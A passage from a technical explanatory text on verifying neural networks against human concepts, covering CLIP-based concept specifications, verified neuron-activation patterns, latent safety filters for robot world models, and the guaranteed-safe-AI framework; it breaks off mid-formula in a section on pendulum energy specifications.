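The Audi team had to collect labelled images and train a separate probe for each concept in its specifications. In *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024) instead describe concepts in English and interpret them using CLIP, a model that maps images and text into one activation space. To check that a network predicts "truck" for the right reasons, they specify, for example, that any image it labels "truck" must show wheels more strongly than ears.

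The network is a ResNet18, a standard image classifier, which sorts photographs into ten classes such as trucks, planes and frogs. It classifies 96.7% of test images correctly. The photographs come from RIVAL10, a collection of about 26,000 images in which people also marked 18 attributes, including wheels, wings and tails.

### From a sentence to a linear program

The method has four steps:

1. Turn each concept into a direction. CLIP's text encoder converts dozens of captions, such as "a photo of a metallic object", into activations, and their average gives the direction for "metallic". An image shows a concept strongly if its own activation points in nearly the same direction.
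2. Connect the two networks. The same photograph produces different activations in the ResNet and in CLIP. The team fits an affine map, which multiplies a ResNet activation by a matrix and adds a constant vector, so that the result is as close as possible to CLIP's activation for the same photograph.
3. Choose a box of ResNet activations, such as the one spanning every image that the network classifies as a truck.
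4. Have a solver search the box for an activation that the ResNet's last layer classifies as a truck but that, after mapping, is closer to "ears" than to "wheels".

If no such activation exists, the specification holds throughout the box. Each search took at most a few seconds because all the conditions are linear. The ResNet's last layer and the map are both linear. Cosine similarity divides by the activation's length, but this division appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels.

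Suppose each activation has only two numbers, the direction for "wheels" is (0.8, 0.6), and the direction for "ears" is (0.6, 0.8). A CLIP activation (*p*, *q*) is closer to "wheels" if 0.8*p* + 0.6*q* is greater than 0.6*p* + 0.8*q*, which simplifies to *p* > *q*. If the map turns the ResNet activation (*a*, *b*) into (*a* + 1, 2*b*), this condition becomes *a* − 2*b* + 1 > 0. This test is a linear probe on the ResNet's activation, except that its weights come from captions and a fitted map instead of labelled pictures of wheels and ears.

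Let *a* and *b* each range from 0 to 2, and suppose the ResNet predicts "truck" when *a* − *b* is above 1. At the corner (0, 2) the probe's score is −3, but the ResNet doesn't predict "truck" there, so the corner is not a counterexample. Among the activations for which the ResNet predicts "truck", the score is lowest near (2, 1), where it is about 1. The specification therefore holds.

### Satisfaction relative to a concept map

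Mangal and colleagues define satisfaction using a "concept representation map", a function that gives a number for how strongly an image shows each concept. A classifier satisfies a specification, relative to a map and a set of inputs, if the specification is true for every input when the map's numbers determine which concept is stronger. The definition allows any function as the map, even an inaccurate one. They write that their verification is "sound only with respect to the interpretation given to the predicates" by the map.

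In the two-number example, changing the map to (*a* − 0.5, 2*b*) changes the score to *a* − 2*b* − 0.5. At (2, 0.9), which the ResNet classifies as a truck, the score is now −0.3, so the specification fails. The ResNet and the box have not changed, and each verdict is correct for its own map.

Changing "wheels" to "letterbox" in the captions produces a different direction and perhaps a different verdict, whereas renaming an ordinary probe has no effect on a proof about it. However, CLIP's training determines which direction each word gets, and nobody has proved that the direction for "wheels" matches what people call wheels.

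### Testing the map

The team tested the map statistically. They counted a concept as relevant to a class if people had marked it in more than 70% of the class's training images. Trucks have six relevant concepts (wheels, tall, long, rectangular, metallic and text). Pairing each of these with the 12 others gives 72 comparisons that should hold for trucks, such as wheels ranking above wings. The ten classes together give 522. The team measured how often each comparison held on test images of its class. For trucks, the rates were consistently high except in comparisons involving text.

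The affine map had an R-squared of 0.786 on test images, so it accounted for about 79% of the variation in CLIP's activations. The remaining error was sometimes large enough to change how an image was classified. For instance, CLIP correctly classified one photograph as a plane, while the ResNet classified it as a ship. When the team mapped the ResNet's activation into CLIP's space, CLIP's classifier also classified it as a ship. In a second example, a ship was misclassified as a frog in the same way.

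In both examples the mapped activation repeats the ResNet's mistake, so it is unclear how much the map conveys beyond the predicted class. The 522 comparisons can't settle this because they concern what is typical of each class. A map that used only the class information in a ResNet activation, and always returned CLIP's average activation for that class, would probably pass most of them. Yet it would report wheels for a truck photographed from above with no wheels in view. With such a map, "if the network predicts truck, wheels are stronger than ears" would be nearly a tautology, because both scores would depend only on the class. RIVAL10 has attribute labels for individual images, so a sharper test would be to check whether, among trucks, the wheels score is higher in the photographs where people marked wheels.

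Dankworth and Schwalbe raise two other objections. CLIP can be imprecise about terms for shapes that look only slightly different, such as "circle" and "octagon", which matters for a specification about stop signs. The method also takes every concept from a single layer, although simple visual concepts may be clearer in earlier layers and fade in later ones.

### What the solver could prove

Mangal and colleagues attempted proofs only for comparisons that held on more than 95% of the training images. They tried three kinds of box. The first, and largest, spans all the images that the ResNet assigns to a class, and the second spans only those it assigns correctly. For the third, they grouped images that activate similar sets of neurons and drew a box around each group, which gave 11 boxes for trucks and 10 for cars. When a specification failed, the solver calculated the largest violation in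 the box. Violations were smaller in the second kind of box than in the first, and generally smaller still in the third. They concluded that the properties hold "only in small regions".

Two truck boxes and one car box had no violations of any specification, but each contained only one image. The lower and upper limits of such a box are equal, so the proof covers a single activation. Running the network and the map once on that image would give the same result.

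Some of the failures in the largest boxes were to be expected, because a comparison could qualify even if it failed on almost 5% of the training images. As with the missed toxic texts, a single such image in the box makes the proof fail. The team attributes many other violations to parts of the boxes that don't correspond to any meaningful image.

They also tested CLIP itself as the classifier, using boxes centred on the average activation of each class. The solver found a counterexample to every specification, even when the box extended only a quarter of a standard deviation either side of the average. This is unsurprising, because the estimate used for the toxicity boxes, applied to CLIP's 512 coordinates, puts the worst corner of that box about 5.7 standard deviations below the average score. Assuming a bell curve, a comparison that holds for 95% of images has an average only about 1.6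 standard deviations above zero, so the worst corner would score below zero.

These boxes probably contain almost no photographs. The largest extends two standard deviations either side of the average in each coordinate. If the coordinates were independent and normally distributed, only about one image in 20 billion would fall inside. Real coordinates are correlated, so the true share is higher, but there is no evidence that the box covers most trucks. To check that the boxes represent real images, the team had an image generator produce pictures from the average activation of each class. The pictures for "car" had recognisable features of cars, but this tests only the centre of the box.

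### What separating the two steps achieves

The method replaces a human concept with a second learned model, which people can test but cannot prove correct. In return, the argument has separate formal and statistical steps. A reviewer can check the formal step by running the linear program in another solver, and the statistical step by using labelled photographs to find where the map is wrong. Adding a concept requires only a few captions instead of a new set of labelled images.

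As with the pedestrian box, however, the proof doesn't reduce the labelling needed to support a claim about real trucks. A successful proof over a region shows that the map's output indicates more wheels than ears for every image there that the ResNet classifies as a truck. Among these images, the map is wrong exactly where the human version of the specification fails, so labelling them to test the map is the same as testing the specification directly. The proof would reduce the labelling if earlier tests of the map on other images were reliable evidence about these ones. CLIP's directions might be reusable across vision networks in this way, but each network needs its own affine map.

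*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda by 14 specialists, proposes using large pretrained models as "constrained assistants rather than trusted oracles". It argues that a perception component that outputs "pedestrian" should also give its evidence, its uncertainty and the conditions under which its answer is reliable, and should report "unknown" when those conditions fail. The comparison of wheels and ears has no "unknown" answer. Even for a photograph of an empty sky, one of the two directions will normally be closer. A team could require a minimum difference between the scores before accepting either answer, but would have to choose that minimum from labelled images.

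### Regions that decode into pictures

In the driving study by Parameshwaran and Wang, each point in a region is a set of eight numbers, which the image generator's decoder can turn into a greyscale frame of 80 × 64 pixels. An engineer can therefore pick any point in the "right turn" region and see what road it shows, which is not possible with a box of ResNet activations.

Decoding points into images lets an engineer test the region's purity directly, which was impossible for the toxicity regions. If 459 random points from the region all decode to images of right turns, the sampling formula used earlier gives 99% confidence that at least 99% of the region's volume does too. The engineer can also decode a counterexample and judge whether it shows a plausible road or just a blur.

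The argument still depends on two assumptions about the generator. The first is that points between the recorded frames also decode to right turns. The region is the convex hull of the sampled points, so it includes every mixture of them. The decoder's continuity, the reason Parameshwaran and Wang give, does not guarantee that these mixtures decode to right turns. If two right turns have the codes (−1, 0) and (1, 0), a straight road could have the code (0, 0), halfway between them. The generator is designed to group codes into as many as 16 clusters, so a hull around points from several clusters may include gaps where the decoded frames show something else.

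The second assumption is that the controller gives nearly the same steering output for a reconstructed frame as for the original. This matters because the proof covers reconstructed frames, but the car's controller receives frames from the camera. The stated aim is a difference of about 1% of the output, which is too small to reverse the steering direction. If this limit held for every frame, a proof of which way the controller steers on the reconstruction would also hold for the original. The team can measure the difference on recorded frames but can't guarantee the limit for new ones. The generator may leave out an unfamiliar object, such as a fallen branch, and then the proof covers an image of an empty road while the controller receives one that includes the branch.

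Compression does make verification faster, since checking a controller from the pixels took between three and five seconds instead of less than one.

### Patterns of active neurons

Another approach derives the region from the classifier itself. In a ReLU network, each hidden neuron is either active (its output is above zero) or inactive. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (Geng, Le and colleagues, 2022) describes a class by listing some neurons that must be active and others that must be inactive. In the earlier probe, whose two hidden neurons computed *a* − *b* and *b* − *a*, the pattern "first active, second inactive" describes every point where *a* is greater than *b*. Unlike a box, this region extends indefinitely.

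To find the pattern for the digit 1, the team ran the training images of 1s through an MNIST classifier with four layers of 256 neurons. The pattern includes each neuron that was active in at least 99% of the images or inactive in at least 99%. The verifier Marabou then proved that the network classifies every possible input that follows the pattern as a 1. Of the 1,135 test images of 1s, 959 (84%) follow it. By contrast, small boxes around the training images cover none of the test images, because even the two most similar images of the same digit differ by more than the boxes allow.

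Images that follow the pattern without showing a 1 would be purity failures. At the 99% setting, 7,815 of the 10,000 test images follow the pattern for their own digit, and 24 follow the pattern for a different one. The results list none of these 24 for the digit 1, although Geng and colleagues also show an image labelled 7 that they say the verified pattern classifies as a 1. They suggest that such images are ambiguous to people too, and that the labels are at fault. The verifier can't settle whether they are right, because that requires judging the pictures themselves.

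They call the verified pattern a candidate "machine-checkable definition" of the digit 1, which assumes that images with the same pattern show the same digit. The pattern defines what this network reliably treats as a 1. If the network had learned to mistake a certain style of 7 for a 1, those 7s could activate the same neurons, and the proof would still succeed. A person can check which labelled images follow the pattern, but the list of neurons is unreadable, with about 745 entries for the digit 1.

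In *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024) shorten these lists. Their basic algorithm removes one neuron at a time, reruns the verifier, and restores the neuron if the proof fails. For the digit 1, this took 745 verifier runs, reduced the pattern to 491 neurons, and raised its coverage of test images from 70% (lower than the 84% in the earlier paper) to 98.6%. A version that removes random groups of neurons took 27 runs and covered 93.7%.

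The higher coverage is less informative than it seems. A verified pattern can contain only inputs the network classifies as 1s. As the algorithm drops conditions, the region grows towards the set of all inputs the network classifies as 1s, and its coverage approaches the share of 1s the network recognises, which researchers can measure directly by running the network on the test images. The shorter pattern may still help researchers identify which neurons matter, but Geng and colleagues leave interpreting individual neurons to future work. They also estimated patterns for VGG-19, a much larger image classifier, but could not verify them because the network is too big for current tools.

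### Searching for broken rules

A team can also use concept-based specifications to search for failures rather than to prove there are none. Dankworth and Schwalbe (2025) propose searching for images that break rules such as "red and octagonal implies stop sign". Linear probes estimate how strongly the network's activations indicate "red" and "octagonal", and fuzzy logic combines these estimates with the network's "stop sign" score into a truth value between 0 and 1 for the whole rule. An attack program then makes small changes to the image that lower this value.

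Suppose the probes give 0.9 for red and 0.8 for octagonal, and the network gives 0.95 for stop sign. In one common fuzzy logic, "red and octagonal" has the value 0.9 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.7. The rule is fully true because 0.95 is higher than 0.7. If a change to the image lowers the stop sign score to 0.1 without changing the probes' outputs, the rule's value drops to 1 − 0.7 + 0.1 = 0.4.

If an image breaks this rule outright, the network has failed to recognise it as a stop sign, so an ordinary attack could also have found it. The rule narrows the search to failures in which the probes still detect red and an octagon. Other rules can expose failures that an ordinary attack does not search for. For example, under "not octagonal implies not stop sign", the search may find an image that the network still classifies as a stop sign although the octagon probe no longer detects an octagon.

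One advantage of a search over a proof in activation space is that it produces an image people can inspect. If they still see an octagonal stop sign, the classifier was right and the octagon probe was wrong. Dankworth and Schwalbe expected this to be common, since probes are imperfect and may be easier to fool than the network's reasoning. But a search that finds nothing does not prove that the rule holds.

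In October 2026 Dankworth and Schwalbe, now with two co-authors, reported experiments on several image classifiers and on a security-related task involving program code. Training networks on the rule-breaking examples made them about as robust as ordinary adversarial training did, and it removed semantic biases more effectively, such as a reliance on features that merely accompany a class. Retraining also changes the network's activations, so a probe for "octagonal" may stop working, a problem the 2025 proposal had anticipated. A team would have to test the probe again before using it in another search or proof.

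## Failure detectors inside the world models of robots

The probes discussed so far read activations computed from an input that already exists. A robot lifting an open bag of sweets has to detect a spill before it happens, so some engineers run a probe on future activations predicted by a network called a *world model*. Its encoder turns the current camera images into an activation, which roboticists usually call a latent. A second part, the dynamics model, predicts the next latent from the current one and the robot's next action. Feeding each prediction back into the dynamics model simulates the future for any sequence of actions. Engineers train both parts on recordings of the robot, without specifying physical quantities such as where the sweets are.

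### From a failure classifier to a safety filter

Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, used a world model to build a *latent safety filter*, which overrides a robot's actions when they would lead to failure. In their main experiment, people labelled the recorded frames in which sweets had spilled. The team then trained a small classifier to give a latent a negative score if it shows a failure and a positive score otherwise. This classifier is a probe with its decision boundary at zero.

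The classifier recognises a spill only once sweets have fallen out. To act sooner, the filter uses a reachability computation, which finds the latents from which the robot can still avoid failure. It gives each latent *z* a value

V(*z*) = min{ ℓ(*z*), max V(*z*′) },

where ℓ is the classifier's score, *z*′ is the predicted next latent, and the maximum is over the robot's possible actions. The value is the worst score the robot will encounter if it acts as well as it can. For example, suppose a bag that the robot has just yanked upwards scores 0.8, because nothing has fallen yet, but every possible action now leads to a spill with a value of −1. The yanked bag then has a value of −1, although the classifier labels it safe. If a bag at rest scores 1 and its best next step, a gentle lift, has a value of 0.6, the bag at rest also has a value of 0.6.

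Before each action, the filter predicts the next latent and checks its value. If the value is above a small threshold, the robot takes that action. Otherwise it takes the action with the highest value.

Computing the value function V exactly is infeasible, because even the smaller latents have hundreds of numbers and those in the Skittles experiment had about 98,000. Nakamura and colleagues approximated it with reinforcement learning. In a simulation where an arm had to lift a block from between two others, the value function flagged a failure at step 14, when the neighbouring blocks began to tip, while the classifier flagged it only at step 28, after they had fallen. On a real arm with an open bag of Skittles, a deliberately poor control policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 attempts without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it. The filter also worked on Skittles bags of other colours but failed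 to prevent spills from bags of M&Ms, which are stiffer.

The human labels enter the computation only through ℓ. If the annotators had counted a spill only when more than ten sweets fell out, the value function and the fallback actions would allow nine to fall. If they had swapped the two labels, the same computation would produce a policy optimized to spill. The fallback can also favor actions that the classifier misjudges, because it picks the action with the highest value. If the classifier misses sweets that fall behind the bag, an action that drops them there can score as well as one that drops none. Solving the equation exactly would not correct this, and Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that even an optimal value function would offer assurance only with respect to the data used to train the world model and the classifier.

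### Hot wax and an opaque bottle

*How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) tests what happens when the camera cannot show whether the robot is failing. A robot arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to keep the wax below 72°C. An infrared camera supplied the labels, and an ordinary colour camera showed little more than whether some of the wax had melted. The team trained one world model on colour images alone and another on colour and infrared images, using 180 recordings of a person controlling the arm. They then built a safety filter on each.

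The default policy left the pan on the hotplate, so the filter had to lift it. The filter did so in all 20 trials with infrared images, but in only 3 of 20 with colour images alone.

To measure how much the latents revealed about overheating, the team trained linear probes on them. The probe for colour images was 87.0% accurate, but its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on safe and unsafe frames, was only 62.6%, where guessing gives 50%. The team estimated that the colour latent removed about 22% of the uncertainty about the safety label, compared with 80% for the infrared latent.

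The remedy was to use the infrared camera only during training. A third world model received colour images but had to reconstruct both the colour and the infrared images from its latent. Its filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials with no infrared camera on the robot. The model had become better at predicting the consequences of actions, in particular that lifting the pan is safer than leaving it. Its latent was no more informative about the current temperature, since the estimate was 15%, slightly below the original 22%.

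The filter still did not identify the right time to intervene. The temperature scale appears to run linearly from 57°C to 77°C, which would mean that the filter with infrared input intervened at an average of about 71°C, with a standard deviation of 1.5°C. The filter trained to reconstruct infrared images intervened at about 67°C, with a standard deviation of about 4°C, and was safe in these trials because it intervened early.

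In the second task, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice, and a spill of more than five grains counted as a failure. A probe on the colour latent detected spills with 99.4% accuracy once they had happened, but a full bottle looks like an empty one before the tilt. Over half of the short action sequences that caused a spill had a predicted failure probability below 0.2. When the model also had input from a touch sensor on the gripper, only one did.

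Here the team left the world model unchanged and recalibrated the filter. They recorded 50 spills and set the threshold so that the filter would allow about 12% of spills. In new trials with a full bottle, the colour and touch filters each let the robot pour 14% of the time. With an empty bottle, where pouring was harmless, the touch filter allowed it 60% of the time and the colour filter only 18%. The difference between the colour filter's two rates is well within the sampling error for 50 trials each, as expected if it cannot distinguish a full bottle from an empty one.

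### Two states with one latent

Suppose a pan at 65°C and a pan at 75°C look identical to the camera. They produce the same latent, so any classifier on that latent gives both the same answer. "Safe" is wrong for the hotter pan, and "failure" is wrong for the cooler one. More training data or a more flexible classifier cannot change this.

A proof about the classifier's boundary cannot reveal the error either, because the query and the proof would be identical if both pans were safe. The same applies to the value function, which is also computed from the latent. This is the same problem as in the earlier example of the pedestrian and the life-size poster, but here the error affects every later step of the robot's plan.

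One objection is that a robot receives a stream of images, and two states that look alike now may soon look different. Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026), in *Latent Safety Filters*, examine when this helps. If the missing quantity affects later latents, an estimator may be able to recover it from their history. But they also construct a system in which the missing quantity never affects later latents. They illustrate this with a cart balancing a pole on a track that extends 2 metres either side of its centre. The encoder keeps the pole's angle and rate of rotation and discards the cart's position and speed. Without friction, the pole's motion depends only on its angle, its rate of rotation and the force applied to the cart, so the latent model can be exact.

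Two simulated runs started with the pole in the same position. In one, the cart began at rest in the centre of the track and ran off the end after 9.0 seconds. In the other, it began 1.5 metres from the centre, moving at 0.5 metres per second, and ran off the opposite end after 1.8 seconds. The latents, commands and prediction errors were identical throughout, so a monitor restricted to those signals could not have detected which cart was about to leave the track.

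A driving network's late layers may similarly discard information that a safety engineer needs. A different encoder can recover what the first one dropped, but not information missing from the images. Detecting wax may require another sensor.

### A margin against prediction error

Proofs are more useful for a different problem. A safety filter usually evaluates a latent that the dynamics model has predicted, and the prediction may differ from the latent the encoder computes when the moment arrives. If the two are at most *e* apart and the classifier's Lipschitz constant is *L*, then

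|ℓ(predicted) − ℓ(actual)| ≤ *L* × *e*.

A predicted score above *L* × *e* therefore guarantees a positive score for the actual latent. For the two-number pedestrian probe, *L* is 5. A predicted latent of (3, 2) has a score of 12, so if the prediction error is at most 0.5, the actual score is at least 12 − 2.5 = 9.5. The probe's answer cannot change as long as the prediction error is below the certified radius of 2.4.

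Errors can build up over several steps. Suppose each prediction adds an error of up to 0.1 and the dynamics model can double any existing error. The bound on the total error then grows from 0.1 after one step to 0.3, 0.7, 1.5 and, after five steps, 3.1, which exceeds the radius.

*Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees* (Lutkus, Wang et al., 2025) extends the margin to a robot under continuous control. It uses a barrier function *h*, a score on latents that is positive in the certified safe region. The controller picks actions for which the latent model predicts that *h* will fall no faster than α*h*. If the model is exact, *h* falls more slowly as it nears zero and never crosses it. If the model's error in the latent's rate of change is at most γ, *h* may drop below zero, but never below −*L*γ/α, where *L* is the Lipschitz constant of *h*.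 With *L* = 5, γ = 0.1 and α = 1, the designer has to allow for values down to −0.5.

Their safety theorem also assumes that the region, including this extra margin, contains only latents that no unsafe physical state produces. This is the purity premise, with "safe" as the concept, and calculating *L* × *e* does not help to establish it. In the example that Mootz and colleagues construct, every latent corresponds to at least one unsafe state, so no region meets this condition.

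The margin thus accounts for differences between the predicted and actual latents, but not for differences between the actual latent and the world. Even if the colour camera's latent for the hot pan is exactly as predicted, so that *e* is zero, the filter can still be wrong about the pan's temperature.

Mootz and colleagues add a second margin for this remaining gap. They define the *fibre defect* as the largest drop in true safety between a reference state and any other reachable state with the same latent. In one of their examples, the barrier value is 0.5 and the defect is 0.4, so the true safety level is at least 0.1. The defect is finite only if there is a limit to how much the hidden quantity can lower true safety. Calculating it requires a formula for true safety and a way to tell which states are reachable, and nobody has either for "no sweets on the table".

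They estimated both margins for 60 small encoders of the cart and pole. Half were trained with an extra objective that made the cart's position easy to read from the latent. These had larger prediction errors on average (1.29 against 0.96) but a much smaller median fibre defect (0.032 against 0.803). After subtracting both margins, 29 of the 30 encoders with the extra objective still had a region where the estimated bound indicated safety. None of the 29 other encoders that could be included had one. A low prediction error is therefore poor evidence that a latent contains the information a safety classifier needs. The experiment needed data on the cart's true position, so it does not provide a way to certify an encoder from images alone.

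### Why the margins are expensive

The Lipschitz margin can also be too large to use. People label frames only as safe or failed, so a classifier's score tends to change sharply over a short distance. If the score is limited to between −1 and 1 and rises from −1 to 1 over a distance of 0.1, its Lipschitz constant is at least 20. A prediction error of 0.05 then requires a margin of at least 1, and no latent can score above 1.

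The problem carries over to the value function. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, proved that, under mild conditions, the bound on the value function's Lipschitz constant grows in proportion to the classifier's. They trained a smoother classifier on the same yes-or-no labels by penalising steep changes in its score, and they trained the value function on more of the actions the robot would normally take. With both changes, a real robot arm completed its task safely 80% of the time, compared with 38% for a filter that switches abruptly to the fallback policy. A smoother score makes the margin practical, provided that the transition spreads over a longer distance and the score is not just rescaled.

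Replacing the worst-case error with a statistical bound can also reduce the margin. *Pixels to Proofs* (Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) applies conformal prediction to the errors on held-out recordings to get a range for the errors on new ones. The planner then requires every latent within the accumulated range to pass the failure classifier. A 5% risk over ten steps allows 0.5% per step, and a finite bound then requires at least 199 held-out transitions.

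They also calibrate the classifier. Using held-out images that a simulator has labelled as violations, they choose a threshold that only a small share of violations exceed. This step does address the gap between the latent and the world, but it relies on labelled examples, and the probability holds only if new scenes resemble them. The proof begins after the threshold is fixed.

### Safe actions refused

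Calibration can limit missed failures for any latent, but a poor latent makes the filter refuse many safe actions. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) proposes a way to measure this effect from recorded actions labelled safe or unsafe. It groups similar latents and actions into cells and defines the *overlap* as the share of safe actions whose cell also contains an unsafe one.

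Suppose one cell contains nine safe actions and one unsafe action, and another contains ten safe actions. A filter that gives one answer per cell can reject the unsafe action only by refusing the whole first cell, including 9 of the 19 safe actions. The overlap is 9/19, or 47%. The same count over all cells proves that no such filter can refuse a smaller share of safe actions than the overlap without accepting a recorded unsafe one. The overlap depends on the size of the cells, and a trained classifier can do better by separating actions within a cell.

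The team tested three filter designs in a simulated maze, where a ball had to avoid the walls and a block visible only in the camera images. The first put a classifier on the world model's existing latent. The second added the safety labels to the world model's training, and the third trained a separate encoder on those labels. All three used a threshold meant to accept 2% of unsafe actions.

| | Existing latent | Jointly trained latent | Separate safety encoder |
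|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 96–97% | 94–96% | 44–46% |
| Safe actions refused | 30.2% | 31.8% | 16.1% |
| Unsafe actions accepted, all | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Unsafe actions accepted, caused by the block | 15.3% | 11.6% | 2.9% |
| Reachable goals reached | 39% | 32% | 72% |

The first two filters met the overall target but accepted far more of the actions that the block made unsafe. Walls presumably made most of the other unsafe actions dangerous, and the ball's position and speed are enough to predict those. An average guarantee can hide failures on the cases that depend on the missing information, as the 1 − γ guarantee did for right bends.

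The team also built 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same action was safe in one scene and unsafe in the other. The filter on the existing latent gave the same answer for both scenes in every pair, refusing the action in 484 pairs and accepting it in 116. The block was in the images, but the encoder had left it out of the latent. The separate encoder's filter got both scenes right in 86% of pairs. However, 6% of its episodes ended with the ball touching a wall, compared with at most 1% for the other two.

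### When the predictions are wrong

The value function depends on the dynamics model as well as the classifier, and the dynamics model can make a dangerous action look harmless. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives the example of a simulated car driving into a failure region that is missing from the training data. In the predicted images, the car suddenly jumps to a safe place. The classifier correctly labels the predicted car as safe, but the prediction itself is wrong.

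To detect such cases, they trained several networks to predict the next latent and used their disagreement to measure uncertainty. Their filter treats high uncertainty as another kind of failure, so the robot avoids actions whose effects the model has not learned. In 1,000 simulated attempts to pull a block from a stack, the failure rate was 41% without a filter, 30% with the earlier latent filter, and 20% with the new one. The share of unfinished attempts rose from 1% to 8%. Their statistical guarantee limits how often the filter flags familiar situations as unfamiliar, but not how often it misses dangerous ones, because they had no examples of those for calibration.

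The networks can also agree on a wrong prediction. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) simulated a car on a slippery patch that made it travel 1.5 times as fast as in training. The networks' disagreement stayed low until the car crashed.

Their alternative is to compare each predicted latent with the one the encoder computes a moment later. Recent errors determine the radius of a ball around the next prediction, and the filter uses the lowest value it can find in that ball. This search has the same purpose as the *L* × *e* margin, but it looks for the worst case instead of bounding it with a Lipschitz constant. It is less cautious, but it may miss the true minimum. When camera images arrived late on a real arm carrying a tomato in a dustpan, the filter prevented about twice as many failures as the best earlier filter.

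Cao and Bansal say that the method provides no formal safety guarantee. They prove a limit on how often the actual latent falls outside the ball, but the limit is loose. With their simulation settings, it is 47% of the steps in a 100-step episode, with 95% confidence.

Comparing predictions with observations also can't reveal a quantity missing from both. In the example with the cart and pole, the predicted and actual latents agree perfectly as the cart leaves the track, so a filter that becomes more cautious only when they disagree would not react.

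### The probe in guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a general scheme for proving that AI systems are safe. The scheme has three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, a *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

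In a latent safety filter, the encoder and dynamics model correspond to the world model, the failure classifier to the specification, and the reachability computation to the verifier, although the computation is a learned approximation and proves nothing. A proof about the classifier's boundary would therefore establish a property of the specification. It could show that small changes to a latent do not change the classification, but not that the specification describes spilled sweets or overheated wax.

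The guarantee that Dalrymple and colleagues describe holds only "relative to the world model", and they do not claim that the model will be free of errors. They want it to represent its own uncertainty, for instance by keeping many candidate models and weighting them by the evidence. They also rank world models by the assurance they could provide. A trained black-box simulator, the category closest to a robot's latent model, is near the bottom. Models that human experts have audited rank higher, and models formally verified as sound abstractions of physical laws rank higher still.

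In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson makes much the same objection as Smith did in 1985 and adds that the most serious threats from AI involve systems too complex to model in enough detail. For example, proving that a new DNA sequence is harmless to people would require a model of its effects on the human body. Even with such a model, someone would have to measure the starting conditions accurately enough for the proof to apply.

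Defenders of the framework, including co-author Nora Ammann, reply that they are not promising absolute certainty. Engineers already rely on calculations about simplified models of bridges and aircraft, and a conditional guarantee can be valuable if its assumptions are explicit and testable. The model can be deliberately conservative, allowing for more outcomes than could really occur, so it does not have to predict everything. The first applications can also be narrow ones where good models exist.

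The reply is strongest when the model has an explicit variable for the quantity that matters. If an engineer's model of the pan included its temperature but the robot had no thermometer, the model could allow for any temperature between 57°C and 77°C. A verifier would not certify leaving the pan on the hotplate. The robot would be overcautious, but the proof would account for the missing measurement.

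A learned latent has no entry labelled "temperature", and if the encoder represents hot and cool pans the same way, widening the range of latents may not capture the difference between them. The defenders' approach would require engineers to identify the missing variable first. Kim and colleagues could identify it because they had deliberately chosen a task that hid it, and they warn that such gaps are harder to find in more complex environments.

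## Tasks in which definitions or rules fix what a concept means

Some concepts have an exact definition. A short program can compute the largest of four numbers, the position on a game board after a list of moves, or the energy of a pendulum. A verifier can then compare the network's answer with the correct one, and a successful proof establishes that the network is right. Ordinary certificates leave out this comparison because nobody can write a formula for a pedestrian or a toxic message.

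### Comparing a network with a computable truth

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 small transformers to read four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest, and proved lower limits on each one's accuracy. The simplest proof runs the network on all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs and counts the correct answers. The average accuracy was 99.92%. This is a proof about the concept itself, because the checking program computes exactly what "largest" means.

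Running every input takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations, and each extra number in the input multiplies the work by at least 64. The team found shorter proofs by working out how the networks solve the task. Each network gives about 3.4 times as much attention to a number as to a number smaller by one, and then copies what it attends to, so the largest number dominates the output.

One of the shorter proofs uses part of this explanation. The attention layer blends the contributions of its inputs, so the network must answer 50 on the input (10, 20, 50, 30) if it answers 50 on simpler inputs that contain 50, 30 and only one of the other two numbers. The proof therefore has to check only inputs with at most three different numbers. It needs about four million times fewer operations than the full count and guarantees an average accuracy of 95.3%. Even shorter proofs replace parts of the network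 with approximations and assume the worst case for the remainder. The best of these guaranteed about 70%, and some guaranteed almost nothing, because a proof has to allow for many small errors all adding up in the same direction, even if they never do in the real network.

An engineer who only wants an accuracy figure would do better to test the network on random inputs. If it makes one error in 1,000, the engineer can be 95% confident that it is at least 99.5% accurate. The short proofs are more useful for testing whether people understand the network, since Gross and colleagues found that a more faithful explanation gives a tighter guarantee for a proof of the same length. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method for this purpose and cites further work on it by Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025).

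The same approach would work for a probe that reads a board position. Suppose a network receives the moves of a noughts and crosses game as a list, and a probe on its activations predicts whether the centre square holds a cross. Replaying the moves gives the correct answer, so nobody has to label the data. Even ignoring the rule that a game ends when someone wins, there are only 986,410 possible lists, so a computer can run the encoder and probe on every one. It can also determine purity and coverage for any region by checking where each activation falls. Chess has far too many games for this, so a proof would need an explanation of how the encoder keeps track of the pieces, and the guarantees above weakened quickly even for networks with a single attention layer.

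### Laws of physics as specifications

An earlier project at DeepMind used a physical law as the specification. Qin, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019), in *Verification of Non-Linear Specifications for Neural Networks*, trained networks to predict the next state of a swinging pendulum from its current height, horizontal position and speed of rotation. Friction slows the pendulum, so its energy can never rise. For a pendulum of mass *m* and length *l* at height *h*, rotating at speed *ω*, the energy is

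E = *mgh* + ½*ml*²*ω*²,

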